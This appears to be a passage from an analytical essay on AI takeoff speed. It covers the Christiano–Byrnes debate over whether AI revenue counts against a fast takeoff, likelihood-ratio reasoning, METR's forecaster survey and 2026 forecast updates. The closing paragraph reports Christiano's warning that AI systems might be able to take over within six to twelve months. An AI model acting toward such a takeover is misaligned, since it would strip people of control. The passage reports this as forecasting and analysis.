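The doubts about the revenue figures hardly affect the result. With the lower ceiling, the ratio is 3.0 at $105 billion and 3.2 at $135 billion. Even if actual revenue were $240 billion, belief in a fast takeoff would fall only to 21 per cent. Christiano warned that revenue depends on accounting, since a sale between two firms counts as revenue but the same work done inside one firm does not. He thought the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure, but on a scale of tenfold steps either would give a similar answer. The result depends much more on the assumption that the fast view spreads its probability evenly.

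### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejected that assumption. He thinks takeoff will probably be fast, by which he means less than two years between people widely knowing roughly how to build human-level general AI and the explosion. But he doubts that large language models are even an early form of such AI. He thought Christiano had asked how much money a different kind of software would make, noticed that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't imply any particular amount, and then attributed a prediction to people who had never made one.

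Byrnes compared this to a mistake in physics. Nobody can work out the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the law of conservation of energy. It would be absurd to conclude that the law implies a probability spread evenly across orders of magnitude, from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to lower one's confidence in the law once the half-life was measured. A physicist would instead use other knowledge about atomic nuclei. Byrnes would likewise forecast AI revenue from what current systems can do and how large their markets are. The revenue, whatever it turned out to be, would no more lower his confidence in fast takeoff than in plate tectonics.

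Christiano answered that this works only for a theory of general AI that makes no claim about takeoff speed. If language models transform the world before general AI arrives, takeoff is gradual, whatever general AI does afterwards. Anyone who forecasts a fast takeoff therefore also forecasts that today's kind of AI will stay below some level of impact, perhaps $10 trillion a year. Byrnes could hold that only growth from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would count against his view. Nothing so far should then have changed his forecast, but he would need to explain why AI could earn $1 trillion and not $10 trillion.

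Christiano granted one realistic exception. Someone who expects general AI very soon, for reasons unrelated to language models, can say that language models won't have time to earn that much before then.

Byrnes suggested another possibility, in which language models become as important as the internet or the car and then level off. He expected them mainly to assist clever people rather than replace them, because they were poor at inventing new concepts, learning them permanently and repeatedly building on them without going astray. A later kind of AI that could do this reliably might lead to runaway progress within a couple of years. He said he was not very confident in this. Christiano accepted the idea of a plateau but asked for a probability distribution over where it would occur, so that each tenfold rise in revenue without a plateau would count as evidence against the forecast.

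Byrnes also thought the bottom of the range was too easy to pass. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. No sensible person would have predicted that AI would stay below $1 billion forever, so passing that mark was not evidence of anything. If the range starts at $1 billion, it has four steps, and revenue of $120 billion gives a ratio of about 2.1, which lowers a belief of 50 per cent to 32 per cent. Anybody who was at 50 per cent in 2023 and had already allowed for the first billion would also end up at 32 per cent.

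Christiano did not think the first billion in revenue had been obvious in advance. Few people could be sure that a system trained to imitate human writing would handle customer support or write code that engineers wanted. Byrnes agreed that people who had not expected this, himself included, should change their minds about language models. Having done so, he did not think he could learn anything more from the revenue total, and he was mostly surprised that it was so low.

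Christiano has the stronger argument about whether the fast view predicts anything. A fast takeoff requires a world that earlier AI has not transformed, so a transformed world would refute the view. But Byrnes is right that nobody derived the even spread from a theory of takeoff. The ratio of 3 applies to someone who had no idea how much AI would earn before an explosion, and the ratio so far is 1 for someone with a definite reason to expect a plateau at a few trillion dollars.

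Revenue is also evidence about whether present methods will lead to transformative AI at all. In the same exchange, Christiano said his probability that scaled-up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25 to 50 per cent. He thought the rapid growth in abilities, revenue and investment was almost certain if deep learning was on course to do this, and had perhaps a 25 per cent chance otherwise. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise a probability of 25 per cent to about 57 per cent, slightly higher than the 50 per cent he settled on. The same revenue can make an explosion seem nearer and also less likely to be sudden.

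### Evidence that runs only one way

Until an explosion happens, revenue data can only count against the fast view. Christiano accepted this and compared it to a disagreement about when the world will end. Alice thinks it will end at a certain time, and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment before then. Until the world ends, each day that passes makes Bob's view less likely.

The calculation is balanced, even though it looks unfair to Bob. One person in the table currently gives a fast takeoff a 24 per cent chance, with the ceiling at $10 trillion. If the fast view is right, there is a 52 per cent chance that the explosion comes before revenue rises another tenfold, so this person's overall chance of seeing that is about 13 per cent. If the explosion does come first, their belief in a fast takeoff rises to 100 per cent. If it does not, their belief falls to about 13 per cent. Weighted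 by their chances, the two outcomes average 24 per cent, which is the person's current belief.

Someone who predicts a fast takeoff should therefore expect the evidence to shift gradually against that view even if it is correct. Gradualists should not treat a long run of small pieces of evidence in their favor as independent confirmations, because they all come from the fact that no explosion has happened yet.

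### Which evidence bears on a late explosion

Christiano's calculation treats fast takeoff as a single hypothesis, but in some versions AI earns almost nothing before the explosion, while in others it first takes over nearly all of the research. Suppose someone gives fast takeoff a 50 per cent chance, with 20 points on the first group of versions and 30 on the second. Suppose also that revenue above $100 billion had a 10 per cent chance under the first group, an 80 per cent chance under the second and a 95 per cent chance under gradual takeoff. These numbers are invented, as are those in the next table.

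After revenue passes $100 billion, the overall probability of a fast takeoff falls from 50 to 35 per cent, but the probability of the late explosion rises from 30 to 33 per cent. The versions of fast takeoff in which AI earns little account for nearly all of the loss, and some of their probability moves to the late explosion.

The next table compares only the late explosion with a gradual takeoff. Loop strength here means the strength of the software loop with the chip supply held fixed.

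| Observation | Chance if takeoff is gradual | Chance if AI explodes after near-full automation | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the explosion, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends stay smooth | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| AI revenue passes $100 billion a year | 95% | 80% | 1.2 for gradual | 46% |
| Loop strength stays near 0.3 over several new models | 50% | 20% | 2.5 for gradual | 29% |
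| Loop strength climbs towards 1 over several new models | 20% | 60% | 3 for explosion | 75% |

The likelihood ratio for smooth capability trends is near 1 because, in both scenarios, people still do much of the research and companies keep buying chips until a late stage.

Revenue is only slightly better evidence. An AI that can do most AI research can also do much other paid work, so the late explosion predicts high revenue too. The likelihood ratio differs from 1 because a company might keep its best AI for its own research, or research automation might finish before other industries had time to adopt AI. Revenue of many trillions would be stronger evidence, since by then the world would already look much as gradualists expect.

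Loop strength is different because its value depends on which story is right. In the late explosion, better software is enough to keep AI research accelerating. In the gradual version, the loop also needs more chips and factories, so its strength should stay below 1 when the supply of chips is fixed. Measuring loop strength could therefore move a forecast either way before any explosion.

The invented ratios for loop strength are modest because a low reading today is compatible with an explosion, and a rising one is compatible with a gradual takeoff. The loop may strengthen late, as AI takes over the last human tasks, and a rise may be temporary. A flat reading would be stronger evidence against an explosion if AI had taken over much of the remaining research in the meantime. The estimates published so far disagree too much to justify even these ratios.

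Forecasters also cannot multiply the rows together as if they were independent evidence. A better coding model raises benchmark scores, revenue and the speed of research at once, so giving all three full weight would count the same improvement more than once.

### METR's pilot survey

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what would change their minds (METR, 2025). Eight had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten were superforecasters, who have unusually good records on general questions.

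The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute of an older one, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. The median expert gave this tripling of the pace a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 per cent.

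METR then asked for the same forecast assuming that AI had passed certain tests. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent. The superforecasters' median odds rose as if the result had a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' barely moved. METR concludes that this one observation would settle most of the groups' disagreement about acceleration.

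Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. Arithmetic also limits how far an expected result can raise a forecast. Someone who gives the tripling a 20 per cent chance, and is 90 per cent sure that AI will pass a test, cannot reasonably raise that 20 per cent above about 22 per cent when AI passes.

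The groups disagreed more when asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts in the survey thought a tripling in the pace of AI progress more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. They also disagreed about what a tripling would do to the world. METR asked about disasters on the scale of COVID and about world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Two people could therefore agree about the pace of AI progress and still disagree about whether takeoff would be fast by Christiano's economic definition.

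Eighteen people are too few to represent a wider group, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this pilot to show how experts disagree about acceleration. Interview studies have been no larger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists two earlier ones, with eight and five researchers.

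The last two-year period that could meet the condition in METR's question is 2027 and 2028. METR later estimated that models at Anthropic had recently been improving about twice as fast as before, but that estimate used a different measure and covered only one company.

### Larger panels

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

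That error is smaller than it sounds. A commenter on the report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts still underestimated progress, as both experts and superforecasters had on three other benchmarks in the institute's earlier work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that by June 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If Naam's extrapolation of 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra is right, AI had passed the eight-hour mark by September. Yet assuming human-level general AI arrives this century, the same experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters'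 median was 2047.

A forecaster whose benchmark forecasts are repeatedly too low should raise the next one, but need not move their date for general AI by as much. Someone can believe both that AI will soon beat every programming test and that the remaining human tasks will take decades. The misses do undermine confidence in the panel's dates for research automation, which depend more directly on skills like programming.

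### Forecasts that moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will automate coding and research. Christiano's calculation concerns how sudden the change will be rather than when it will happen, but the updates show how much particular evidence changes the forecasts of people who follow the data closely.

Forecasts have sometimes depended more on the model than on the data. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the forecasting model since April of that year had moved the median date for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence had.

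In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median forecast for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), new measurements had persuaded him that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one. If the doubling time stayed at four months, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

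By August the group was looking for better evidence, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to automating a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up engineers (the uplift). Their favourite is the second, which extrapolates the growth of the uplift minus 1. For example, if uplift rose from 1.5 to 2 in six months, the excess over 1 would have doubled, so the method would forecast an uplift of 3 after another six months and 5 six months after that. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

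After METR published its investigation of Anthropic, the forecasts moved sharply. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. Roughly, a company with such an AI would do better than one with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They calculated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They also said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but probably none that would change the main conclusion.

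Such a large change from a single report is hard to justify when METR's range for the speedup was so wide. But earlier evidence had come mostly from surveys and companies' accounts of themselves. A reader who had put a low probability on any doubling by late 2026 should have raised it substantially.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people changed their forecasts because they had not taken earlier evidence seriously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks whether readers really needed three people from METR before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50 per cent, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

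### The September paper

Two months before METR's report, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, argued that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) conclude that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

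The paper is good evidence that serious people from rival companies and universities consider an explosion possible. It adds less new data than its list of authors might suggest. Its statement about the threshold cites Cunningham and colleagues, so counting both would count the same estimate twice.

Chan and colleagues take their figures for the return to research from Ho and Whitfill's work on three areas of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90 per cent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range is entirely above 1. Using the average of the central estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

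The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, as it does now, and uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so progress becomes about ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take 17 months. But λ = 1.40 is above the usual limit of 1, and means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 37 if it were 0.6. All three figures leave out shortages of chips and data, which would lengthen them, and the one-off jump in research when automation is completed, which would shorten them.

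The authors acknowledge most of these doubts and the problem of measuring returns while compute was growing quickly. They argue for preparation because the stakes are high, and they do not estimate the probability of an explosion.

Christiano's forecast has also changed. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months, and that companies should pause. If explosive economic growth began on that schedule, AI would be earning far less than the gradual view requires. AI revenue would have to rise more than 80-fold in about a year to reach even $10 trillion before then. By Christiano's 2023 calculation, explosive growth at such low AI revenue would count as a fast takeoff.
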